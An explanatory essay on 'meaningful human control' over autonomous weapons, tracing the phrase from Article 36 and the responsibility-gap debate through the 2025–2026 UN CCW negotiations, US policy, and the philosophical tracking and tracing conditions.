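# Meaningful human control as a test of whether people remain in charge of AI

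## Where does the phrase come from, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Meaningful human control is a standard for judging whether people are in charge of an automated system. It requires enough control to shape what the system does and to make it fair to hold someone responsible for the outcome, which a person's presence alone does not guarantee. The British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase in 2013, in the dispute over autonomous weapons, and philosophers later developed it into a general account of control over machines.

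### Autonomous weapons and the case against them

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives much the same definition in *Autonomous weapons systems*. Armed drones like the Predator fall outside it. The philosopher Peter Asaro points out in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that although much of their flying is automatic, a human crew still chooses the target and fires. An autonomous weapon doesn't have to be a single robot. A computer could use images from a surveillance drone to direct a missile launched from somewhere else, and Asaro counts the whole arrangement as one weapon system.

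Sensor-fused weapons, which armies already own, come much closer to meeting the definition. Article 36, in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), explained to diplomats in Geneva how they work. A commander picks an area shortly before launch. The weapon's sensors search that area for a particular signature, such as the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine, and the weapon strikes the first object that matches, without further input from the commander.

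Critics have raised three objections to letting this go further. One is that machines may be unable to make the judgments the law of war requires. An attacker must tell military targets from civilians (distinction) and hold back when the expected civilian harm would be excessive for the military gain (proportionality). A sensor-fused weapon that detects hot engines could mistake a school bus for a military vehicle. Better sensors might prevent that, but Article 36 also argued that the same object can be a lawful target today and a protected one tomorrow, depending on who is using it and for what. It is even harder to decide whether a civilian has forfeited protection by joining the fight. Under ICRC guidance, that depends on whether the act is likely to do harm of a certain gravity, whether it causes that harm directly, and whether the person did it to help one side against the other. Asaro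 doubts that anyone can turn such questions into code.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin disagreed. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any action the law forbids, and argued that machines might even obey the law better than soldiers do, because a machine can be sacrificed where nobody would expect a person to sacrifice themselves. Asaro replied that software this good could advise a soldier instead of replacing one. That is a fair answer, but it shifts the argument from what machines can do to how they should be used. An objection based on what machines can't do holds only until they can do it, and AI has improved a great deal since 2012.

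So Asaro separates whether a machine could make these decisions acceptably from whether it ought to make them at all. The second objection, that a machine should not decide on a human life, does not depend on error rates. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN rapporteur on unlawful killings, who called the use of unmanned systems to deliver force in policing an "affront to human dignity". Human Rights Watch complains of algorithms that "reduce people to data points". Defenders of the weapons reply that one either accepts such a principle or does not, and the argument stops there. Asaro tries to take it further by pointing to the law itself, which was written for human agents and requires them to deliberate before they kill. This will probably not persuade someone who thinks the purpose of the law is to save civilians by whatever means.

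### The responsibility gap

The remaining objection is that nobody may be responsible when the weapon makes a mistake. This objection did the most to make *control* the central word, and it was first raised outside discussions of war.

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from how people ordinarily assign blame for machines. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The division depends on the operating manual, even the unwritten one that everybody knows for candles. Because it describes what the machine will do, it gives the operator control, and with control comes responsibility. This division fails for machines that learn. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that films the ground it crosses, records how hard the crossing was, and uses those records to choose its own route. It drives into a hole. The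 operator didn't command the turn that led there, and the programmer wrote a sound algorithm. The vehicle gathered the data behind that turn on Mars, after the programmer's work was over. Nobody had enough control over the turn to answer for it. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible.

Society can absorb the cost of a lost rover, but Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) asks who is responsible when a machine does something that would be a war crime if a person did it. In Sparrow's example, an aircraft directed by an advanced AI bombs soldiers who have surrendered, not because it malfunctioned but for reasons of its own. Blaming the programmers may be unfair, since they may have warned the buyer of this risk and cannot foresee everything a learning system will do, just as parents cannot answer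 for children who have left home. The commanding officer seems a better candidate, because officers already answer for artillery shells that miss their targets, but blaming the officer becomes less fair the more the machine chooses its own targets. Nobody can punish the machine itself, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who is too independent for the commander to control but too immature to blame. Since a just war requires that somebody can answer for each death, Sparrow concludes that sending such machines to war is unethical.

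How widely the argument applies depends on how autonomous the weapon is, and Sparrow accepts that existing systems are still close enough to artillery to fall outside it. Matthias, too, allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling a learning elevator without disclosing its dangers. Releasing a machine you know to be unpredictable is itself an act you can be responsible for. The gap therefore seems to depend on how much control designers and commanders have given away. This suggests an obvious remedy, which is for them to keep enough control that somebody stays responsible, but it is hard to say how much is enough.

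### How Article 36 came to the phrase

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". This was hard to reconcile with a doctrine note the Ministry of Defence had published two years earlier. The note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry added that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without asking anyone, would be only a small technical step. It thought this would be entirely legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly.

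Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) set the promise beside the doctrine. Both could stand, the group saw, so long as "human control" meant very little. Nobody plans a weapon for which no human being sets any mission parameters at all. If setting parameters counts as control, then the minister had ruled out nothing. Article 36 therefore asked the government to commit itself to *meaningful human control over individual attacks*, and named three minimum requirements:

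- The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason the system has proposed a given object as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects.
- A human operator must start the attack by a positive action.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

The words "individual attacks" are important. An attack may cover several targets, but in Article 36's view control stops being meaningful once a machine carries out a series of attacks that each require a fresh assessment of the target and its surroundings. Article 36 set out the legal reasoning in an April 2016 background paper. The Geneva Conventions' First Additional Protocol places its duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", meaning people. If a weapon searched a whole province for targets for a week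 and its owners called that one attack, a single judgement at the start would cover everything, and the law would lose most of its effect even though its wording had not changed.

People had talked about human control of weapons before 2013. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, traces earlier uses but credits Article 36 with the full phrase "meaningful human control". It also explains why "control" was a better choice than the existing terms, which were mostly variations on "human in the loop".

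The loop is the cycle of decisions that ends in the use of force. The US Air Force divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon does not fire until a person decides it should. With a human *on* the loop, the machine runs through the steps by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out of* the loop, it runs with nobody supervising. These terms are handy for describing a person's place in the loop, but they don't specify what the person can do from there.

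Article 36's memo of November 2013 makes the point with the example of a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. This person is in the loop, because the weapon cannot fire without them, but if a wire ran from the light to the weapon instead, the weapon would hit exactly the same targets. Asaro had described a similar case a year earlier, writing that a poorly trained operator who must approve each of a stream of designated targets, without the time or knowledge to judge it, "may be no better than an automaton".

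The button-presser appears to have operational control, meaning direct, moment-to-moment steering or approval of what a machine does. (Soldiers also use "operational" for the level of command between tactics and strategy.) One possible fix is to require real operational control, with a well-informed person behind every shot. Sparrow expected such a requirement to come under pressure because combat keeps getting faster, especially in the air, and an enemy can jam the radio link that remote approval depends on. The first country to drop the requirement would gain an edge, and others would have reason to follow. Matthias worried more generally that people cannot supervise a machine that knows more than they do or works too fast for them to follow. A usable standard has to explain what the button-presser lacks without requiring direct human control of every action.

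Article 36 was flexible about the word "meaningful", and in its 2016 paper it treated the word largely as a marker for work that governments still had to do. The term rests on two premises. Hardly anyone accepts a machine that applies force with no human control, and pressing a button without understanding does not amount to control, so the line must fall somewhere between. The group preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate", which shifts with the context, and to "effective" or "sufficient", which concern outcomes. It also liked that the word suggests human meaning rather than something administrative.

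The phrase's vagueness helped it spread. By 2015, an open letter from AI researchers was calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", as Popular Science reported in *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic, in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets *without meaningful human control*. But because the phrase is vague, nobody can tell what a ban based on that definition would cover until someone says what the control consists of.

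### Two attempts to give it content

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, feared that the phrase would otherwise become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase. They looked at how armed forces already use weapons and asked what separates those cases from the button-presser. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range sees only what sensors and computers supply, and may have seconds to decide. Horowitz and Scharre still count this as control, because the pilot combines the readings with knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether the shot is lawful. At least 30 countries also operate defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles or rockets without a person deciding on each shot. People control these systems by setting the rules of engagement, switching the systems on, and watching them so they can switch them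 off.

They drew three components of meaningful human control from such cases. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Third, the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, ensure effective control over its use.

Horowitz and Scharre did not want a stricter standard. A rival proposal in 2014, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, required full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly calling off the attack. They objected that nobody has had that much control over a projectile since the first thrown rock. The objection is a good one, but it relies on their assumption that weapons in uncontroversial use are under adequate control, and a case in their own footnotes casts doubt on that.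 In 2003 a US Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq and killed the pilots, which Horowitz and Scharre cite as a real example of the accountability problem that the standard is meant to solve.

A year later Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), began from the other end, with what makes any technology controllable. (Moyes ran Article 36.) They arrived at four key elements:

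- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. It should fail gracefully, and an operator should be able to find out why it acted as it did.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use.
- A person acts in time, while the information is still fresh, and timely intervention remains possible afterwards.
- There is accountability to a certain standard, which reaches the organisations behind the system as well as the user.

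For Roff and Moyes, control begins in design and training, continues in the commander's judgement during an attack, and ends with whatever process is used to hold people accountable.

The two lists largely overlap. Both pairs want a person who understands the weapon, the target and the setting and then decides, and both want much of the work done before anyone fires. The button-presser has too little information to meet the requirements on either list.

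Horowitz and Scharre reject any general duty to be able to abort an attack, calling it unworkable and without precedent, while Roff and Moyes keep a potential for timely intervention on the list. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Roff and Moyes allow "another system" to intervene when events move too fast for people. This may weaken their requirement more than they intended, since it leaves open who controls that second system.

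Accountability also has a different role in each scheme. Horowitz and Scharre treat it as a result of control, because people who decide knowingly can answer for their decisions. Roff and Moyes make it part of control, on the ground that people who expect to face consequences take more care. That is psychologically plausible, but control was supposed to explain why someone can fairly be held to account, and it cannot explain this if being held to account is part of control.

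They disagree most about the level at which people must exercise control. Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether control belongs with the general who sets the rules of engagement, the officer who orders a strike, or the engineers who design the weapon. Roff and Moyes insist that people must control each attack at the tactical level, and say that no order from higher up can make up for the absence of that control.

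### What a standard has to supply

These disputes show that anyone who wants to judge control must specify, among other things, who holds it. In a planned air strike, lawyers, staff and commanders may choose the target while a pilot releases the bomb, so the standard has to allow several people to share control without dividing it so finely that nobody has it.

A definition of meaningful human control must also specify what people control. UNIDIR noticed early on that people were using the phrase without specifying this, and that control over a weapon, over its critical functions and over each individual attack are three different requirements. An army could control a weapon through careful design and testing without controlling each attack.

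There also has to be a test for whether people have control in a given arrangement of people and machines. The lists of 2015 and 2016 are closer to inventories of things that help. Horowitz and Scharre come nearest to a test by asking whether the operator knows enough to ensure that the action is lawful, but that relies on the law of war and would be of little use for a car or office software. Philosophers later proposed a more general test, under which the system must respond to human reasons and its conduct must trace back to a person who understands it.

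Finally, the standard has to specify how much control is enough, and Article 36 admitted that it had no answer. Its 2016 paper describes a weapon that attacks a group of fighting vehicles one by one. If the vehicles are close together in an area the commander knows, one decision can reasonably cover them all. As the vehicles spread out over a larger area that the commander knows less about, the decision at some point stops being a judgement about those vehicles. The law does not specify where that point is. Roff and Moyes expected the line to be a political choice, which left it to the governments that continued to argue in Geneva after 2016.

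## What have governments agreed that control over a weapon requires?

Governments have agreed, in a non-binding report, that lawful use of autonomous weapons requires some form of control and human judgement. An expert group of a United Nations weapons convention adopted the report in Geneva in September 2026. The group's December 2025 draft was much more specific about what the control consists of, but a few states insisted on removing large parts of it in the last week of talks.

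### A convention that works by consensus

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013, when they agreed to convene an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) began work in 2017.

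In 2023 the parties told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An instrument can be a treaty, but also a declaration with no legal force. Leaving this open let states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one work on the same text. But delegates argued over wording without knowing whether it would ever be law, and opponents of a treaty had reason to resist any language that sounded like one.

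Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, began chairing the group in 2024 and led thirty days of formal meetings. He kept a "rolling text" of draft provisions and revised it as the talks went on.

### How "meaningful" became "context-appropriate"

The Geneva drafters settled on "context-appropriate", although Article 36 had rejected "appropriate" as too dependent on context. The November 2024 version called for "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, puts judgement first, in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

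The word "judgement" suited the United States, whose own rules call for appropriate levels of human judgment, while campaigners used "control". Pakistan made the most useful attempt to explain why a text might need both. The South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), describes the distinction Pakistan's delegates drew in September 2025. Judgement means answering questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Control means being able to act on the answers by starting, stopping or redirecting an attack. A supervisor who can see that a strike is unlawful but cannot stop it has judgement without control, the reverse of Article 36's button-presser.

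Not everybody accepted Pakistan's reading. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that delegates at the same session were still debating what the whole phrase meant. The word "meaningful" remained in use outside the negotiating text. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from November, still calls on states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". During the group's last session, a Korean peace organisation and a German political foundation held a side event on the retreat from "meaningful", according to the meeting page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

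The change of adjective probably matters less than its critics fear. Article 36 had left "meaningful" largely undefined, and a vaguer word does little harm if the text then describes the control. Referring to context also has some merit, because a weapon that targets warships on the open sea needs less supervision than one used over a town. The risk is that each government decides for itself what its context requires, and how freely it can do so depends on the measures that follow the phrase.

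### The five measures, applied to one munition

The December 2025 draft made context-appropriate human judgement and control necessary for using autonomous weapons in line with international law. States "should" ensure it through a list of measures, which the drafters did not mean to be complete:

- People operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and pays due regard to ethics.
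- Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time.
- People can deactivate the weapon in good time, and/or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
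- The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

Suppose an artillery officer launches a loitering munition, a drone with a built-in warhead that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. The officer sends it to search a square ten kilometres on each side for two hours and to destroy a truck-mounted rocket launcher if it finds one. Nobody will approve the strike. The draft's definition covers this munition, because it still includes a weapon when a person has only set the parameters of the target.

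**The chain of command** requires somebody to make a legal assessment, and the officer can do much of it before launch. The officer knows that rocket launchers are military equipment, and can find out who lives and drives in the square and weigh what the warhead would do near houses. But the officer cannot look at the truck that the munition eventually hits. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that the legal duty to verify a target applies to that particular truck, because knowing that launchers in general are lawful targets does not establish whether the object a sensor has picked up is a launcher or a civilian van. Sari (2026) concludes that nobody can fully meet this duty when activating the weapon. If that is right, the officer's assessment covers only the category of target and the area. The draft did not settle whether the software does the rest or somebody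 has to watch a camera feed and be able to step in.

**Anticipating the effects** of this mission is difficult because of how long the flight lasts and how large an area it covers. The number of strikes and the type of target are easier to anticipate, because the munition has one warhead and searches for one type of target. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour crosses the square in ten minutes, so the traffic on a through road could be replaced a dozen times during the flight, and what the officer knew about that road at launch is soon out of date. If the munition instead searched a square two kilometres wide for fifteen minutes, it would cover a twenty-fifth of the area in an eighth of the time, and the officer could know a good deal about who was there. The draft required the officer to anticipate the effects "adequately" but gave no figures.

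**The rule on mission parameters** would let the munition fly around a hill but would stop it from leaving the square to follow a promising convoy, or from adding fuel trucks to its list because it had found no launchers. The rule would also stop the munition from learning in flight to treat any truck with a long tube on the back as a launcher. Software that accepts a weaker match as the battery runs down is harder to classify. The specified target is still a rocket launcher, but the munition is more likely to hit something else. An engineer could call this a sensor setting rather than a mission parameter, and the draft would have allowed that reading because it ruled out only "significant" changes and did not define a mission parameter.

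**Deactivation** reopens the dispute over whether people must be able to call off an attack, and the words "and/or" accommodate both sides. If the enemy jams the radio link, the munition can still comply by destroying itself when the two hours are over. That protects anyone who might have found it in a field the next day, but not a family that drives into the square after half an hour.

**The limit on area and targets** requires the munition to stay inside the square and attack only military objects. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats this as a limit to things that are military *by nature*, such as tanks, warships and military radars, which excludes things that are military only because of how they are being used. Its example is a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. On this reading,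 the officer could not add troop-carrying buses to the munition's list, because a bus, unlike a rocket launcher, may no longer be a target in two hours.

With identical settings, the munition might satisfy all five measures over a stretch of front that civilians have left but fail several over a market town. That result is sensible, and it gives "context-appropriate" some content. The button-presser would also fail, because they have made no legal assessment and have no basis for anticipating any effects. However, the measures lack an outside judge, since the armed force that wants to launch the munition also decides whether the context allows it.

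The draft also addressed the responsibility gap by stating that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". This stops a commander from blaming the munition, but doesn't make it fair to blame the commander for something nobody could have foreseen. To deal with that problem, the draft relied on its measures for anticipating and limiting effects.

### What the final report kept and what it lost

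The group adopted its final report early on 5 September 2026, with the clock officially stopped on the 4th. Early in the session, Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegates to keep the paragraph on the human role and accept nothing weaker than the existing draft. The group kept the paragraph but changed it. The report requires "control and human judgement" to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, and describes how people exercise them.

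The new word order was among the most disputed points of the session. "Human" describes both nouns in "human judgement and control", but it may describe only "judgement" once "control" comes first. Hankyoreh 21 reports that Portugal, Pakistan and others objected because a reader could then take control to be something the machine does without people. It lists the United States among the states that wanted "human" moved. Human Rights Watch nevertheless reads the final text as affirming that *human control* and judgment are required. Because the text allows both readings, the states have agreed more on the wording than on what it requires.

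A few hours before the report was adopted, Türkiye's delegate said how the country interpreted it. According to a United Nations transcript of the meeting, the delegate said that the report's references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. The second point changes little, because meaningful human control never required constant direct control, as the munition shows. The first matters more, because if it is right, the report requires no control that existing law did not already require.

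The cuts removed much of the text that would have countered such a reading. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version contains no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. According to Hankyoreh 21, Russia, India and Israel had complained that terms such as explainability and traceability were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham replied with definitions, saying for instance that traceability means recording, preserving and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and actions. Türkiye objected that nobody can demand absolute predictability from a system that learns, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for predictability to be absolute.

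An officer's judgement depends on these four properties. An officer who cannot predict how the munition behaves over snow or in traffic cannot anticipate its effects, however conscientious the assessment before launch. If the munition hits the ice-cream van, an investigator needs explanations and records to find out whether the officer chose a bad area, the maker trained the sensor badly or somebody skipped a test. Without them, the responsibility gap opens again. Part of the idea remains in a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects, which the chair described when In den Bosch presented the report a week later, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That requirement is worth having, but people can know what a weapon is expected to do without being able to find out why it did something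 else.

The draft had also **banned the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit** as the law requires. Hankyoreh 21 found no trace of this ban in the published report. The United States had called it redundant, because another provision already allowed only lawful use. Israel argued that the law requires an attacker to make a reasonable estimate of the harm from the information available, but not to foresee a weapon's effects before using it. The two objections are hard to reconcile. If the ban only repeated the law, keeping it would have changed nothing, but Israel's argument suggests that at least one government thought it went further. Austria protested that the sentence had long been in the text without anybody questioning it.

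The **rule against a system changing its own mission parameters** seems to have been dropped in the final hours. On the afternoon of 4 September, Türkiye was still explaining that it read the paragraph as allowing a weapon to navigate and protect itself within human-authorised parameters. Hankyoreh 21 lists the rule among those missing from the published version. Without it, the officer's decision before launch gives less control, because it covered a particular square and a particular kind of truck, which the system might then change.

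The same comparison shows that the **limit on the number of engagements** is gone. Without it, a reusable drone with a dozen missiles could carry out a series of attacks based on a single human decision, which Article 36 had sought to rule out by insisting on control over *individual attacks*. The change makes no difference to a munition with one warhead.

Human Rights Watch also reports that the text lost its references to design and development. A related paragraph, on not manufacturing or acquiring weapons that nobody can use lawfully, had disappeared a day before the end of the talks. According to the chair's explanation in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" would have weakened duties that states already have. The chair therefore left the whole paragraph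 for future negotiations, and Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted its removal. Such cuts concentrate the standard on the moment of use, when most of what determines an officer's control is already fixed; for example, nobody can add an abort channel or a better sensor to a munition in flight. States must still conduct legal reviews of new weapons under their existing obligations, and these reviews catch some of the problems earlier.

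The text no longer refers to ethical considerations, so it leaves out the objection that a machine should not decide whether a person lives or dies. Under this text, a weapon that complied fully with the law of war would raise no further question. Human Rights Watch also reports that the drafters narrowed the report's scope from international law in general to the law of war, which excludes policing. The ICRC had warned in August that armed forces would not be the only buyers, and that weapons built to attack people could end up in law enforcement, where force must be a last resort.

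The July draft report, issued before the final session, no longer limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. The ICRC asked the group to restore this limit and to add a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by the presence of people.

The duties became less demanding, but the definition remained broad. The report covers any combination of weapons and technology that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without an operator's intervention. The chair stated for the record that this depends on what the system can do, whatever its designers intended. The chair also distinguished between a category of targets, from which the machine selects, and a specific group that planners have already selected. The definition covers a munition sent to find any launcher in the square, but apparently not one sent against a particular column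 of launchers that the officer has already identified.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari sees a difficulty in the words "operating together". In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may validate it, and any of several weapons may fire, with the roles changing as the situation does. People may therefore be unable to tell in advance which combination is the weapon system. This is a problem for the standard of control, because an officer can hardly control a system whose parts are not settled until it fires.

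### The decision of November 2026

The report went to a review conference of all the parties in November. By then 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, more than half of the total, so they would have won a majority vote.

Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, describes a push led by Austria and six other countries to negotiate a treaty within one year. An all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections, and on 21 November the delegates accepted a weaker mandate, "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. The experts have two years to write it, but any state can still block the result, and whether it will have legal force is undecided. The Science Diplomat reported the same month, in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons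 rules without committing to a treaty*, that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from both the United States and Russia.

Hardly any government argues against human control. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that such control is an important way of ensuring compliance with the law. It added that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control, that existing law is enough, and that autonomous weapons might even reduce the harm of war. Austria used almost the same words about humans remaining in control, but it wants common legal limits, arguing that otherwise every country will have its own interpretation. The United States mostly presented its objections as technical, about stating the law accurately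 for countries that have joined different treaties. Türkiye accepted the September text on the understanding that it would not become the basis for a treaty.

The ICRC wants a treaty that goes beyond existing law. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of violations, because a machine would also have to recognise the wounded and those trying to surrender. A government that thinks the commander's judgement before launch is sufficient will find a ban on such weapons excessive, while one that believes somebody must judge the person in the sensor's view has good reason to support it. The September report is compatible with both beliefs, and the drafters of the next text will have to choose between them or find other wording that allows both.

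### National rules, and a supplier that wanted a say

In the meantime, national policy mainly governs these weapons. The best-known example is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Both versions require designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to an annotated edition from the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), the directive applies from design and testing through to use in the field, and it includes guided munitions that can select targets automatically. In this respect it is broader than the Geneva report, from which the references to design and development disappeared. Paul Scharre notes in the commentary that the revision set up bureaucratic structures to support the review of such weapons.

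"Appropriate" judgement can be exercised without a person approving each shot. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a United States paper for the Geneva group, explains that the wording reflects a deliberate decision to permit weapons programmed to make targeting "decisions". The machine does not have to determine whether a target is lawful, so long as people ensure in other ways that the weapon is used lawfully. On this view, the officer who sends out the loitering munition supplies the judgement, and the munition only matches a pattern. That is reasonable where the pattern rarely misleads, but in the market town it relies heavily on a decision the officer made up to two hours earlier. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the department should adopt meaningful human control instead.

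The directive and the Geneva texts both place control within the state, with its commanders, operators and reviewers. A dispute in 2026 raised the possibility that the company that makes the software might also claim some control. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sought assurances from the Pentagon that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in October in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as the law firm Herbert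 Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, published in November. In August a federal court in California had found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

The idea of control partly supports the government's argument. A commander cannot anticipate the effects of a system that an outside company might alter, and the December draft called for a responsible chain of command, which does not include a supplier. But developers often know best where their systems fail, which is why Horowitz and Scharre counted design and testing as part of control. A developer who warns that a model is not reliable enough to choose targets gives the commander necessary information. A company that refuses a use altogether goes further, because it then decides a question of defence policy for which voters cannot hold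 it to account. A government that accepts no conditions from its supplier and has agreed to no treaty on these weapons is constrained only by the general law of war, its own directive and its own courts.

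## What do the tracking and tracing conditions say?

Tracking and tracing are two conditions that an automated system must meet to be under meaningful human control. The system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human reasons that matter in its situation, and to the facts that bear on them. It meets the tracing condition if at least one person who designs or uses it understands both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for what it does.

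The tracking and tracing conditions come from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers in Delft. They complained that lawmakers and engineers had the principle of meaningful human control but no theory of it, so nobody could work out which rules or designs followed from it. In their view, Roff and Moyes had listed its key elements two years earlier but had not defined it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven looked for a definition in the debate on free will, where philosophers had long asked what kind of control makes a person responsible for an action.

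### Guidance control

In 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza described a kind of control they called *guidance control*. A person has guidance control over an action when it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) contrasts this with *regulative control*, which people have only if they could really have chosen and done something else. Fischer argues that responsibility requires only guidance control.

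The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a story in which the musician Frank Zappa decides to play the banjo while a demon named Jerry Garcia stands by, ready to make him play if he wavers. Zappa doesn't waver, so the demon does nothing. Zappa could not have avoided playing, yet he seems as responsible for it as he would be if he were alone, because the deliberation that led him to play was sensitive to reasons. Without the demon, the same deliberation would have led him to put the banjo down if Jimi Hendrix had asked for some guitar instead.

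The test is whether the same process would produce a different action if the reasons bearing on it changed. The process need not take place in a brain, so the test also works for machines.

Fischer and Ravizza require only moderate responsiveness to reasons. The encyclopedia's supplement, *State of the Art*, illustrates this with Matilda, who is enjoying a dance so much that she would not stop waltzing for $100, but who needs money and would stop for $1,000 or more. This pattern is coherent, so she passes. She would fail if she would stop for exactly $1,000 but not for $1,001, because no sane person weighs money that way. If Matilda then hears that her mother has had a serious accident, sees that she ought to go, and keeps dancing, Fischer and Ravizza still hold her responsible. If ignoring a good reason were enough to remove responsibility, we could never blame anybody for knowingly doing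 wrong.

An agoraphobic person who fails to help someone in the street may be excused. They see that they ought to go out, but the phobia makes it extremely difficult to act even on very strong reasons. Drugs, brain lesions and addiction can excuse people in the same way.

The standard for responsiveness to reasons has to be higher for a machine than for Matilda. A drone that detected a surrender and fired anyway, but would have held fire for most other good reasons, would be about as responsive as she is. Her responsiveness is enough to make her blameworthy, but an army that fielded the drone could hardly claim to control it.

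The process must also be the person's own. Fischer and Ravizza think people make it their own by *taking responsibility* for it. They come to see that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for the effects, and they must learn this from evidence, without trickery. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. This person is still responsible for the result because they chose the method knowing it was random. A brainwashed person, by contrast, may respond to many considerations, but through a process that someone else installed.

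The supplement also describes an objection to this second part. If people are responsible only once they see themselves as responsible, someone could escape blame by never seeing themselves that way, yet we often blame people for that failure. Fischer and Ravizza have defended their view against this objection, which comes up again with machines.

### Why the machine counts as part of the decision

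Guidance control belongs to *compatibilism*, a family of theories holding that people can be responsible for their actions even if earlier causes fully explain them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take no side in the dispute about free will, but they argue that the alternatives to compatibilism are of little use for thinking about machines.

Libertarians about free will believe that responsibility requires a special human power to act free of prior causes. A machine has no such power, so nobody seems to be responsible for a decision that people hand over to it. Sceptics about free will think that nobody is ever responsible for anything, which leaves no difference between good and bad control. Older compatibilists such as Hobbes and Hume thought it enough that an action flows from the person's own desires without outside force. That condition is too easy to meet. Article 36's button-presser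 would count as being in control, because nobody forces them to push the button when the light comes on.

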